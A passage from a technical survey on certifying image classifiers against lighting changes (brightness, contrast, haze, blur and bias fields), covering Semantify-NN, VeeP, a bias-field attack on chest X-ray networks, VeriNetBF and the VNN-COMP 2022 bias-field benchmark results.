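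With the order reversed, c stays within 1% of its original value and β adds 0.01 to 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice if white is 1. The intervals centred on 1 look like contrast factors, which fits this reading, but 98 of 100 digits would then fail under a tiny change of light. That would make this network far more fragile than other MNIST classifiers. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) had to brighten digits by 0.15 on average to cause an error in one network and by 0.61 in another. The experiment is good evidence that an exact solver can settle two-parameter lighting questions quickly on a small network, but it is weak evidence of how well such networks handle changes in lighting.

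Kouvaros and Lomuscio also report that larger networks make the program harder to solve and the tool less effective. Widening the parameter range adds very little to the difficulty.

### Clipping and colour as ReLU layers

Mohapatra and colleagues replaced the exact solver with faster symbolic bounds. Their framework, Semantify-NN, writes the lighting rule itself as a small neural network g and connects it to the classifier f. For a fixed picture x, the combined network

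f_sem(p) = f(g(x, p))

takes only the parameters p as input. The parameter set is a box or another simple ball around "no change", so any verifier for pixel noise can process it, provided that it accepts the extra layers.

For brightness and contrast, the layer is

x_i′ = ReLU(c·x_i + β) − ReLU(c·x_i + β − 1).

The first ReLU cuts off values below 0, and the second subtracts any excess over 1. For the pixel that reached 1.06 in the four-pixel example, the layer returns 1.06 − 0.06 = 1. The pixel values are now weights, so the neurons for pixel i multiply c by x_i and β by 1. A CIFAR-10 picture needs 6,144 extra ReLUs, but only those whose input changes sign within the permitted range make the proof harder. On MNIST these include the second ReLU for each pixel in a bright stroke and, if the range contains both brightening and darkening, the first ReLU for every black background pixel. The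 inputs for the background pixels all change sign at β = 0, so splitting the range there removes the sign change for all of them.

Lightness is a colour version of brightness. It belongs to the HSL description of colour (hue, saturation, lightness), in which the lightness l of a pixel is the average of its largest and smallest colour values. Lightness 0 is black and lightness 1 is white. To change l by an amount e, Semantify-NN first computes a fixed number for each colour channel, here for red:

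d_R = (R − l) / (1 − |2l − 1|).

With l′ = l + e, the new red value is

R′ = d_R·φ₁(l′) + φ₂(l′),

and green and blue follow the same rule. Here φ₂ is l′ clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and φ₁ is 1 − |2φ₂ − 1|, a tent that rises from 0 at black to 1 at l′ = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at white. Both are sums of ReLUs:

φ₁(l′) = ReLU(2l′) − 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2),

φ₂(l′) = ReLU(l′) − ReLU(l′ − 1).

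(The published ReLU formula for φ₁ has a sign slip and gives 1 − φ₁ instead.)

A brown pixel with R = 0.6, G = 0.4 and B = 0.2 has a lightness of 0.4, and its three fixed numbers are 0.25, 0 and −0.25. Raising the lightness by 0.1 gives (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), so red gains 0.15 and blue only 0.05. Raising it by 0.4 gives (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), a pale colour closer to white. For a grey pixel, all three fixed numbers are 0, so a lightness change is a clipped brightness shift.

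A transform layer does not help every verifier. Take the four-pixel example again, with alternating weights, c from 0.8 to 1.2 and β from −0.1 to 0.1. IBP ignores the shared c and β and ends up with the box that has a separate radius for each pixel, whose worst margin was −0.40. (Clipping the last pixel at 1 does not change this, since the worst case lowers that pixel.) Symbolic bounds express every pixel in terms of c and β. Only the last pixel can exceed 1, by t = 0.8c + β − 1, so the margin is

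0.4c − ReLU(t).

Over the whole parameter set, t ranges from −0.46 to 0.06. The verifier replaces ReLU(t) with the line joining the ends of its graph, about 0.115(t + 0.46), and obtains a lower bound of 0.297, slightly below the true minimum of 0.32. The proof that failed without the added layer now succeeds.

### Splitting the parameter range

Even with so few parameters, a grid of test settings cannot replace the verifier, because the margin can dip and recover between two points. Two ReLUs are enough to produce the margin

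m(β) = 0.1 − ReLU(100β − 1.2) + 2·ReLU(100β − 1.5).

The margin is 0.1 at β = 0.01 and 0.3 at β = 0.02, but −0.2 at β = 0.015. A grid with steps of 0.01 misses the failing range, from 0.013 to 0.017.

Input splitting applies branch and bound to the parameter range. The verifier cuts the range into pieces and certifies each piece as a whole. Shorter pieces give better bounds because fewer ReLUs switch within them and straight lines fit the remaining ones more closely. In the four-pixel example, one cut at c = 1 is enough to make the overall bound equal the true minimum. For c up to 1, no pixel reaches the upper limit, and the bound is exactly 0.32. For c above 1, the bound is about 0.367. The overall bound is the smaller of the two, 0.32.

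The amount of computation depends on how many parameters the transformation has. Cutting each range into ten gives ten pieces for brightness alone and 100 for brightness with contrast, but 10^16 for the bias fields with 16 coefficients, even though their transform layer is just as easy to write. Mohapatra and colleagues found that very few pieces were enough for changes of colour. Rotation needed about 40,000 because it bends the image set so sharply. For rotation they therefore also used "implicit" splitting, which bounds the output of the transform layer piece by piece but sends all the pieces through the classifier together, with shared linear bounds.

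### How far the certificates reach

Mohapatra and colleagues measured the largest lightness change they could certify, averaged over 200 test pictures. They compared the transform layer, with and without splitting, with the enclosing L-infinity ball. A grid search supplied the smallest change at which they actually found an error. CIFAR-10 pictures and German traffic signs gave these results:

| Network | L-infinity ball | Transform layer | Layer and splitting | Error found at |
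|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00076 | 0.059 | 0.261 | 0.276 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 6 × 2,048 | 0.00043 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00096 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained on noise attacks | 0.001 | 0.119 | 0.324 | 0.330 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.0024 | 0.135 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Traffic signs, trained on altered lightness | 0.00273 | 0.148 | 0.363 | 0.407 |

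For the first network, the ball certifies a lightness change of about a fifth of one step in an 8-bit file. The added input layer extends this to 15 steps, and splitting extends it to 67. Across the six networks, the layer alone multiplies the certified range by 54 to 119, and splitting multiplies it by a further 2.5 to 5. Giving each pixel its own radius barely helps, because the certified change is then at most 0.005.

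The gap between certificate and known error is at most 11% of the range, so an exact solver would add little on these networks. For the traffic signs, training on pictures with altered lightness moved the nearest known error from 0.377 to 0.407 but did not change the certified range. Mohapatra and colleagues attacked each picture towards one randomly chosen wrong class, so the range in which no wrong class overtakes the correct one is probably shorter than these averages.

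Mohapatra and colleagues report their results for combined brightness and contrast changes only as plots. They fix the largest contrast change at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 and show how much brightness change they can certify alongside it. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give numerical results for the same kind of layer on much larger networks. Their tool, VeeP, calls a verifier with symbolic bounds on the parameter range piece by piece, choosing the length of each piece as it goes.

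The choice of length is a trade-off. Pieces that are too short waste calls, and a piece that is too long ends in a failed proof. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen observed that on large networks the time for a piece grows roughly exponentially with its length d, so the length certified per minute follows a curve of the form

v(d) = a·d·e^(−bd),

which peaks at d = 1/b. VeeP fits this curve to recent pieces and also predicts the verifier's lower bound on the margin. It then picks the fastest length at which the predicted bound stays positive. In a comparison without a time limit, this was 4.4 times as fast as halving every piece that fails and 10.2 times as fast as using equal pieces.

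For each picture, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen ran a grid search for the nearest error, then measured how much of the range up to that error VeeP could certify. The following figures are averages over 50 pictures, or ten for the two largest networks (ResNet18 and AlexNet).

| Pictures and network | Change | Nearest error found | Share of range certified | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,000 neurons | brightness | 0.61 | 100% | 0.5 |
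| | brightness and contrast | 0.56 | 99% | 26 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 50,000 neurons | brightness | 0.15 | 100% | 1.9 |
| | brightness and contrast | 0.134 | 94% | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, 311,000 neurons | brightness | 0.42 | 100% | 7.9 |
| | brightness and contrast | 0.30 | 96% | 73 |
| | lightness | 0.39 | 100% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 558,000 neurons | brightness | 0.41 | 100% | 88 |
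| ImageNet, AlexNet, 600,000 neurons | brightness | 0.42 | 92% | 130 |
| | lightness | 0.32 | 93% | 162 |

Adding contrast as a second parameter increases the running time from half a minute to 26 minutes on the convolutional MNIST network, and from 8 minutes on one GPU to 73 minutes on eight GPUs on ResNetTiny. Careful splitting matters most on the largest network, AlexNet, where the halving method certified only 6% of the brightness range within three hours.

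A certified brightness change of around 0.4 is about 100 levels in an 8-bit image. It is not comparable with a noise radius, because it covers only a line of images in which every pixel shifts by the same amount, while a noise radius covers a box in which each pixel can change independently. The ranges in this experiment also start at the original image and run in only one direction, so a brightness certificate covers brightening but not darkening.

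### Haze, blur and camera shake

Several other effects need even less than a clipped brightness change, because they blend the original picture x with a second fixed picture q:

x′ = (1 − z)·x + z·q, with z between 0 and 1.

This blend is linear in the single parameter z. It needs no clipping as long as q is a valid picture, because a blend of valid pixel values is always valid.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze in this way, with a solid colour as q. If the haze is grey, this is the same as centred contrast with a factor c = 1 − z, and the haze colour is the fixed grey value μ. They give the constraints to Marabou, an exact solver, together with the requirement that some wrong class score at least as high as the correct one. They also define an increase in contrast,

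x_i′ = (x_i − 0.5z)/(1 − z), clipped to the range from 0 to 1,

but only test it and do not verify it. The formula is not linear in z, yet it equals 0.5 + c(x_i − 0.5) with c = 1/(1 − z). With c as the parameter instead of z, the two-ReLU layer from Semantify-NN would cover it.

Paterson and colleagues computed the smallest amount of noise and the thinnest haze that cause an error in two small speed-sign classifiers, for each of 30 pictures. Resistance to noise poorly predicted resistance to haze. Both networks misclassified one picture at a noise radius of 0.002, but the haze level needed to cause an error was 0.451 for one network and 0.225 for the other. For another picture, the network that withstood three times as much noise failed at a lower haze level, 0.525 compared with 0.623.

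Their tests also missed an error that lay between the haze levels they tried. The test procedure searches for the haze level at which the label changes, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. Its results matched those of the Marabou solver on all 30 speed signs. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, it reported 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723, where the network labels the truck an automobile. The wrong label persists at 0.15, and by 0.18 the network is right again. The search had started at the midpoint, and once the network classified the picture correctly at 0.25, the search tried no lower levels. A grid with steps of 0.05 would have caught this error, because the failing range is wider than one step.

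Blurring can also be written as the same blend. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) uses the fully blurred picture as q. Each pixel of q is a weighted average of its neighbours in x, and the weights form a small table called a kernel. For example, the kernel for camera shake at 45 degrees averages three pixels along a diagonal. Convolving x with the kernel once gives q, and a layer with one input then blends q with x. Halfway along the range, the picture is a mix of the sharp and blurred versions, which is not quite the same as the blur from a camera that moved half as far.

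Using a later version of Venus with input splitting, Brückner and Lomuscio checked 50 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters. For a 3-by-3 box blur at up to a fifth of full strength, they certified 46 images and found counterexamples for the other four. For a 9-by-9 blur at up to full strength, which removes most of the detail from a 32-by-32-pixel image, they certified 10 and found counterexamples for 40. The solver resolved every case within the 30-minute limit.

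They also tested an earlier method that lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. A proof for the resulting box of possible pictures would cover every blur with a kernel of the given size. On four benchmarks, from small MNIST networks to the ResNet18, the method certified no pictures, even with 3-by-3 neighbourhoods. In nearly every case, the solver found a picture inside the box that the network misclassified.

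## A bias-field attack on chest X-ray classifiers

Uneven brightness, known as a bias field, is a common fault in medical scans, and engineers have worked on removing it for decades. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) used it as an attack, searching for smooth bias fields that make a neural network label a healthy chest X-ray as pneumonia, or the reverse.

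### Where the unevenness comes from

An MRI scanner holds the patient in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio waves and picks up the signal from the tissue with an antenna called a coil. The review *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain* gives three causes of uneven brightness: the magnetic field varies from place to place, so does the coil's sensitivity, and the patient's body disturbs the field. The effect is almost invisible at 0.5 tesla, but at 1.5 tesla and above it is strong enough to interfere with automatic analysis. Trained experts can still read scans with 10 to 30% unevenness, but automatic methods do much worse because most assume that each tissue has a single brightness.

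In X-ray imaging, the unevenness starts in the tube, where electrons from the cathode hit the anode and produce the beam. The beam is weaker towards the anode side, which *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part I)* calls the heel effect. For one large beam, *Patient radiation dosimetry for fluoroscopically guided interventions* shows a dose difference of about 35% between the two ends. Digital systems remove most of this unevenness from later images with a flat-field correction, which uses a recording of the beam with no patient in it.

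### Why correction leaves some of it behind

The usual model of an MRI scan is the true image multiplied by a bias field, plus noise. Hou (2006) notes in *A Review on MR Image Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction* that this closely resembles the product of illumination and reflectance in photography, so correction methods developed for one also work for the other. Low-order polynomials suit the field because it varies smoothly, but according to *Structure and Smoothness Constrained Dual Networks for MR Bias Field Correction* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), they cannot describe fields with a complex shape.

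Correction software has to work out two unknowns, the tissue's brightness and the field's factor, from one recorded number. A pixel of 0.4 may be tissue of brightness 0.5 under a factor of 0.8, or tissue of brightness 0.4 under no field. Simple filters treat all gradual changes in brightness as the field, so they also remove gradual changes that belong to the anatomy. N4, one of the most widely used programs, takes logarithms, which turn the product of brightness and field into a sum. It then adjusts a smooth surface until the brightness values of the tissues form sharper peaks, as *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Preprocessing for Robust Spinal Cord Segmentation in Cervical Myelopathy* explains. This works well in the brain, where each tissue is fairly uniform. In the abdomen and prostate the tissue itself varies a lot, and *VHU-Net* (Zhu, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) notes that N4 performs worse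 there.

Liang and colleagues measured how much unevenness remains after correction. In one set of simulated brain scans, the brightness of white matter had a standard deviation of 22.4% of its mean. N4 reduced this to 14.8%, and their own network reduced it to 9.0%. They also trained a segmentation network, which outlines tissues, on clean scans and then tested it on real ones. Its Dice score for grey matter (an overlap measure from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.637 on uncorrected scans and 0.833 after N4. Correction helps, but some of the medical scans given to a network will still contain bias fields.

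### How the attack searches for a field

Like N4, Tian and colleagues work with logarithms. If b_i is the value of the log field at pixel i, then

log x_i′ = log x_i + b_i, or x_i′ = x_i·e^(b_i).

A log field of 0.1 multiplies a pixel by about 1.105, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.553. The exponential keeps every factor positive but makes the pixels a nonlinear function of the field's coefficients, unlike the polynomial fields defined earlier, for which the pixels were linear in the coefficients.

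Tian and colleagues fooled ResNet50, a standard image network, by choosing each b_i separately with an ordinary pixel attack, but the resulting field looked like noise. They therefore make b a polynomial in position of degree up to 10, with at most 66 coefficients. They also let the attack warp this polynomial by moving a 16-by-16 grid of control points. The warp changes only the lighting and leaves the patient's anatomy in place.

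The search adjusts the coefficients a and the control points θ to maximise

loss − λ_a·‖a‖₁ − λ_θ·‖θ − θ₀‖₁,

where θ₀ is the unwarped grid. The first term rewards errors by the classifier. The other two penalise large coefficients and strong warping, and the weights λ_a and λ_θ set the balance. As in the pixel attacks, the search follows the gradient in small steps, but it updates the parameters of the field instead of the pixels.

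These penalties discourage strong fields but set no maximum, so the attack's parameters have no stated limits. A verifier would need such limits before it could certify a classifier against the attack.

### Success and transfer

Tian and colleagues used a public collection of 5,863 chest X-rays labeled pneumonia or normal. They fine-tuned three pretrained networks, which reached accuracies of 87.82% to 88.94%. For comparison, they ran five pixel attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.1. They attacked each network with full access to it, then tested whether the altered images fooled the other two networks (a transfer attack).

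| Network attacked directly | Success of the bias field | Best pixel attack | Transfer of the bias field | Best transfer of a pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.69% | 100% | MobileNet 7.57%, DenseNet121 14.05% | 1.08%, 0.18% |
| DenseNet121 | 34.49% | 100% | ResNet50 7.78%, MobileNet 5.95% | 2.53%, 1.26% |
| MobileNet | 33.51% | 100% | ResNet50 20.07%, DenseNet121 18.98% | 0.72%, 0.18% |

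Requiring a smooth field thus leaves the attack more than 60 percentage points behind the best pixel attacks. It still beats the weakest pixel attack, the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, on DenseNet121 (29.38%) and MobileNet (30.09%).

The bias fields, however, transfer better between networks than the pixel attacks do. The percentages imply about 550 attacked pictures per test, so a rate of 0.18% is one picture and 14.05% is about 77. Tian and colleagues conclude that smooth fields expose weaknesses that different networks share. That may be right, but the fields may also transfer better because they are stronger, since only the pixel attacks had a fixed limit. The paper doesn't include a test with random smooth fields of the same strength, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

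A further experiment removed the low-degree terms of the polynomial, which describe the broadest changes of light. The main results already leave out the constant term, which would scale the whole picture by one factor. Putting it back changed the success rates by at most about three percentage points, and two runs with apparently identical settings differed by up to two points. Removing more low-degree terms had a much larger effect. At the strictest setting, success against ResNet50 fell from 38.34% to 18.81%, and the rates for the other two networks also roughly halved. Part of the drop may come from having fewer coefficients to adjust, but it still suggests that broad gradients account for much of the attack's success. These are the easiest fields for a scanner to produce. Changing the number of control points made almost no difference.

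To find where the brightness changes matter, Tian and colleagues looked for the smallest part of each bias field that still caused the error. Averaged over 240 altered X-rays that ResNet50 misclassified, these parts were mainly at the top and bottom of the image.

### Could an X-ray machine produce such a field?

Tian and colleagues altered image files and took no new X-rays, but a fault in a real machine can produce a strong gradient. Li, Greene and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of cassette-based digital radiography detectors using standardized image quality metrics*, tested portable detectors whose flat-field correction assumes a particular orientation. In some positions, the system cannot control which way round staff place the detector. If they reverse it, the correction adds to the heel effect instead of cancelling it.

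Suppose the beam's intensity falls from 1.08 at one end to 0.92 at the other. The correction should divide each end by its own value, which gives 1 everywhere. With the detector reversed, it divides 1.08 by 0.92 and 0.92 by 1.08, so the image runs from about 1.17 to 0.85 and the gradient doubles from 16% to 32%. In a real case, Li and colleagues measured a gradient of 33% from edge to edge, which was enough for radiologists to complain about the images.

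A reversed detector produces a brightness gradient that is close to a first-order field and much the same for every patient, whichever network classifies the image. The attack's fields can have degree 10, and the search uses the network's gradients to fit each one to a particular patient's image. The attack shows that smooth fields can cause errors, but it doesn't estimate how often a scanner's own fields do.

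It is also hard to see who would use the attack. Tian and colleagues mention attackers with a financial motive, but anyone who can edit the file and has access to the network could use pixel noise, which succeeds almost every time. A smooth field is more useful if a person will check the picture or if the attacker can't access the target network, but in the transfer tests it fooled the target network on at most about one picture in five.

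For X-rays, a threat model based on machine faults seems more useful than one based on an attacker. Its parameter set could contain gradients in any direction, up to the strength found in maintenance tests, such as 33% from edge to edge. A certificate for that set would cover a fault that has occurred in practice, but not most of the images that the attack altered with higher-degree fields.

### Worst-case fields as training data

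Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, used a similar search to improve a network that outlines the muscle of the heart's left ventricle in MRI scans. They describe a field with 16 parameters, its values at 4 × 4 control points, and interpolate a smooth surface between them. Unlike Tian and colleagues, they set a firm limit of 1 ± 0.3 on the factor at every pixel.

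For each training scan, the method starts from a random field and takes one gradient step towards a field that changes the network's outline as much as possible. Training then penalises the difference between the outlines with and without the field. Neither step needs an expert's outline, so the method can also use unlabelled scans. Chen and colleagues first trained the network for 10,000 steps with ordinary random changes, including changes to brightness and contrast, and then for 2,000 steps with these fields added.

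The gain was largest when labelled scans were scarce. With one labelled patient, training on the fields raised the Dice score from 0.560 to 0.650, while training on worst-case pixel noise raised it only to 0.570. With three labelled patients, the fields raised it from 0.796 to 0.826, and pixel noise raised it to 0.811.

In a second experiment, they trained on healthy hearts only and tested on healthy people and four groups of patients. The average score rose from 0.841 to 0.868. The score for healthy hearts barely changed (0.911 to 0.912), but for patients with a previous heart attack it rose from 0.805 to 0.847. Random fields with the same training penalty averaged 0.852, so the search for damaging fields accounts for more than half of the gain. Worst-case pixel noise with that penalty averaged 0.856.

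All the scans had already gone through N4 bias-field correction, so these scores measure how well the network handles new patients rather than strong bias fields. A single gradient step finds a damaging field but doesn't prove that it is the worst one, so the method can't certify robustness.

### Measured failures in later medical networks

Even untargeted intensity changes can cause many errors. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) estimated how often a classifier keeps the correct label under random changes, using microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly, but its score fell to 62.84% under random brightening and 76.83% under random darkening. The paper doesn't state the range of these changes, so the figures are hard to compare with other results.

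In *MultiDentNet*, the accuracy of a classifier for mouth lesions fell from 95.71% to 87.86% when brightness rose by 20%, and to 83.58% when contrast rose by 20%. Chest X-ray classifiers may be less sensitive to uniform changes. In *LXNet*, all the networks tested performed reasonably well when the same number was added to or subtracted from every pixel, but that result does not cover brightness gradients across the image.

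Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, did test uneven fields, on brain scans of 95 tumour patients. Their field fades from the middle of the scan towards the edges. At the weakest setting, brightness falls by 15% at the centre of each face of the scan volume and by 45% at the corners. At the strongest, it falls by 35% at the face centres and the corners turn black. They gave the scans to five pretrained networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers for use in other tasks, and measured how much the fields changed the relations between patients in those numbers. In all five networks, the change grew steadily as the field got stronger. A separate program for outlining tumours and brain tissue stayed fairly consistent under the same fields, so a shift in these numbers does not by itself mean a wrong diagnosis.

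## Proving robustness to bias fields: VeriNetBF and a CIFAR-10 benchmark

Tian and colleagues searched for harmful bias fields but could not prove that none existed for a given picture. In 2021, *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* presented VeriNetBF, a tool for proving that no field within stated limits changes a picture's label. Henriksen, Hammernik, Rueckert and Lomuscio built it on VeriNet, Imperial College London's verifier for pixel noise. Like Semantify-NN, VeriNetBF puts a transform layer in front of the classifier, but this layer's inputs are the coefficients of a polynomial.

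### One layer for each picture

For a fixed picture, the altered pixels are linear in the coefficients, so multiplying by a matrix is enough to apply the field. Take the row x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) again, with the first-order field a₀ + a₁·i/4. The altered row is

x′ = a₀·(0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) + a₁·(0.05, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8).

The numbers after a₀ are the original pixels, and those after a₁ are the same pixels multiplied by 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1. They form the two columns of the layer's weight matrix. For a field of order k, Henriksen and Lomuscio write the full matrix as

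W = [x⊙b₀, …, x⊙b_k, b₀, …, b_k],

where b_t contains the position values (i/n)^t and ⊙ multiplies two lists pixel by pixel. The columns x⊙b_t belong to the multiplicative field, and the columns b_t belong to the additive one.

For a third-order multiplicative field on a CIFAR-10 picture, W has 3,072 rows and 16 columns, or 49,152 weights. Since these weights contain the pixel values, every picture needs its own layer, but the classifier behind it stays the same. As with Semantify-NN, a noise verifier can then treat the problem as noise on the layer's 16 inputs. Before clipping, the layer reproduces the image set exactly.

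The transform layer has no ReLUs, so a verifier can multiply it into the first layer of the classifier. For the classifier with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1), this gives the margin 0.4a₀ + 0.5a₁. With a₀ from 0.9 to 1.1 and a₁ from −0.1 to 0.1, plain intervals then give the true worst margin of 0.31, whereas computing a separate interval for each pixel gave only 0.05. In a deep network, merging the layers makes the intervals exact only up to the first ReLU, so the later layers still need symbolic bounds. The layers can't be merged if there is a clipping layer between them.

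### How uneven the light may be

The developers let the constant coefficient vary within 1 ± δ and each of the other 15 coefficients within ± δ/15, as described earlier. These ranges allow much less unevenness than the term "bias field" suggests.

With δ = 0.06, the whole picture can become 6% brighter or darker, but each position-dependent coefficient stays within ±0.004. Light that increases steadily from left to right uses only the coefficient of j/W, so it can increase by at most 0.4% across the picture. The quadratic and cubic terms in j/W can raise this limit to 1.2%. A bigger difference needs terms that contain both i and j, which mainly affect the area near one corner. At this setting, the threat model is closer to a contrast change with slight unevenness than to a picture lit from one side.

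Real fields can be much stronger. They often vary by 10 to 20% in MRI, and the reversed X-ray detector produced a 33% gradient. Including a steady gradient of just 10% would require a δ of 1.5, which would also let the constant factor range from −0.5 to 2.5. The transform layer itself does not impose this limit, and Henriksen and Lomuscio note that verifiers with symbolic bounds accept a different interval for each input. An engineer who expects gradients of up to 33% could therefore give the two linear terms a range of ±0.33 and set the higher-order terms to zero.

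### Why 16 inputs are easier than 3,072

VeriNet calculates symbolic bounds for the neurons and uses them in a linear program to check whether any permitted input could make a wrong class win. If the program has no solution, the label is safe. Otherwise, VeriNet uses gradients to look for a real counterexample and splits the problem into smaller parts if the result is still undecided. For bias fields, the developers added GPU support, splitting of the input ranges, and a preliminary pass with symbolic bounds.

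Symbolic bounds take much less computation when the network has few inputs, because each bound needs one coefficient per input and a constant. Henriksen and Lomuscio calculate that carrying lower and upper bounds forward through a network with n inputs takes about as much computation as 2(n + 1) ordinary runs of the network. With 16 bias-field coefficients as inputs, this is 34 runs, compared with 6,146 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

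Back-substitution is a more precise way to compute symbolic bounds. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that it starts from the neuron in question and works backwards, replacing each layer's outputs with bounds in terms of the layer before, until only the network's inputs remain. This combines the weights of successive layers before the verifier has to choose between lower and upper bounds, so it preserves more of the dependence between neurons. In their small example network, with two inputs between −1 and 1, one neuron can never fall below −4. The forward pass gives a lower bound of −5 for that neuron, and back-substitution gives −4.5.

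The extra precision takes more computation because the verifier has to repeat the backward calculation for each layer, so verifiers typically run a forward pass first to get coarse bounds. If these show that a ReLU is always on or always off, it is exactly linear over the permitted range and needs no further bounds. Kouvaros and colleagues also use the forward bounds during back-substitution, to drop neurons as soon as their state is clear. This made bound computation up to 40% faster on large networks such as ResNet18 and ResNet34, with little or no gain on small ones. They still handle brightness, contrast and bias fields by adding layers in front of the network, so any improvement in noise verifiers also helps with lighting proofs.

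Splitting the input ranges also works better when there are few inputs. Halving every range once produces 65,536 pieces for 16 coefficients and about 10^925 for 3,072 pixel values. But a verifier rarely has to split every range, and some splits help much more than others. In VeriNetBF's threat model, the constant coefficient accounts for at least half of the possible change in every pixel, because the other 15 coefficients together contribute at most as much. Halving its range therefore shortens the interval of every pixel that isn't black by at least a quarter. Under L-infinity noise, halving the interval of one pixel value doesn't change the other 3,071.

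Input splitting is practical with 16 coefficients only because the verifier can focus on the coefficients that matter and stop splitting a piece once its bound is positive. The remaining pieces are independent, so a GPU can process many of them at once.

According to *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, VeriNetBF can analyse networks with up to 11 million trainable parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs. The tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and fastMRI, a New York University collection of MRI data. For comparison, the largest network in Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's brightness experiments had about 600,000 neurons. The VeriNetBF figures give the network sizes it can process, not how often it reaches a proof on them.

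### A benchmark with 72 pictures

Other verifiers could attempt the same kind of problem at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. In 2022, the VeriNet team contributed a benchmark that pairs a CIFAR-10 classifier of eight convolutional layers with a third-order multiplicative field with δ = 0.06. Each of the 72 problems has its own network file, containing the transform layer for one picture followed by the classifier, with 45,000 nodes and 363,000 parameters in total. Each problem has a five-minute time limit, so the benchmark can take up to six hours, the competition's limit.

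Because the files contain ordinary networks with 16 inputs, tools needed no special support for lighting. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists these results for the five participating verifiers:

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 2 |
| VeriNet | 69 | 1 | 2 |
| MN-BaB | 36 | 1 | 35 |
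| Marabou | 27 | 0 | 45 |
| nnenum | 4 | 0 | 68 |

α,β-CROWN, which came from a different group, did as well as the tool whose developers had designed the benchmark. The encoding evidently works with more than one verifier, though not equally well with all of them. MN-BaB came second in the competition as a whole but left almost half of these problems undecided. The low counts for Marabou and nnenum may partly reflect a lack of preparation, because their developers did not name this benchmark among the ones they had entered. Both also ran on ordinary processors, while the top three tools in the overall ranking all used GPUs.

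VeriNet settled 56 of its 70 problems in under ten seconds each, and the slowest took 109 seconds. The three tools that found the counterexample each took less than five seconds.

Noise problems from the same competition were much harder for these tools. Two benchmarks used CIFAR-10 networks with about 11,000 neurons, a quarter of the size of the bias-field network, and each had 72 noise problems with the same time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 32 problems on one network and 39 on the other, and VeriNet settled 24 and 31. This fits the argument about the number of inputs, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Each radius in the noise benchmarks was at most 70% of the smallest one at which an attack succeeded, which kept the problems close to the point where the label changes. The bias-field benchmark uses the same δ for every picture, so many of its problems may be far from that point.

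A noise certificate would need a radius of up to 0.12 to cover the same images as the bias-field proofs. That is almost four times 8/255, the radius at which even specially trained networks reach only about 40% certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy also has to count the test pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so 69 proofs on 72 pictures do not establish a certified accuracy of 96%. The benchmark's description gives neither the classifier's accuracy nor the rule for choosing the 72 pictures.

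The description also does not mention clipping between the transform layer and the classifier. If pixels run from 0 to 1, any pixel above 0.943 can exceed 1 at this δ, and in the far corner any pixel above 0.893 can. For pictures with such bright areas, the proofs may not apply to the clipped versions a camera would store.

### Tools that answered "safe" without a proof

Two other participants, CGDTest and VeraPak, reported the label as safe for 71 pictures, more than any of the verifiers. CGDTest looks for counterexamples by gradient descent, and VeraPak, in its competition set-up, tested a discrete selection of points. Neither method proves that no counterexample exists. Both tools reported the label as safe for the one picture where the verifiers had found an error.

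The 2022 scoring rules penalised this only slightly. A tool received 10 points for each correct answer, lost 100 for each wrong one and earned a bonus for speed. CGDTest was the fastest on 55 problems and scored 731 points, between α,β-CROWN with 736 and VeriNet with 721. A tool that always answers "safe" can score about as well as one that supplies proofs when nearly every label is safe.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules, which now deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give no bonus for speed. Under these rules, CGDTest's answers would have earned 560 points on the bias-field benchmark, while α,β-CROWN and VeriNet would have earned 700 each.

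The 2026 organisers also require counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly, whereas earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside them to allow for rounding errors. This matters for bias fields because 15 of the 16 coefficients have a range of only ±0.004, so a tolerance that is negligible for a pixel value could be a noticeable part of that range.

### Lighting in later competitions

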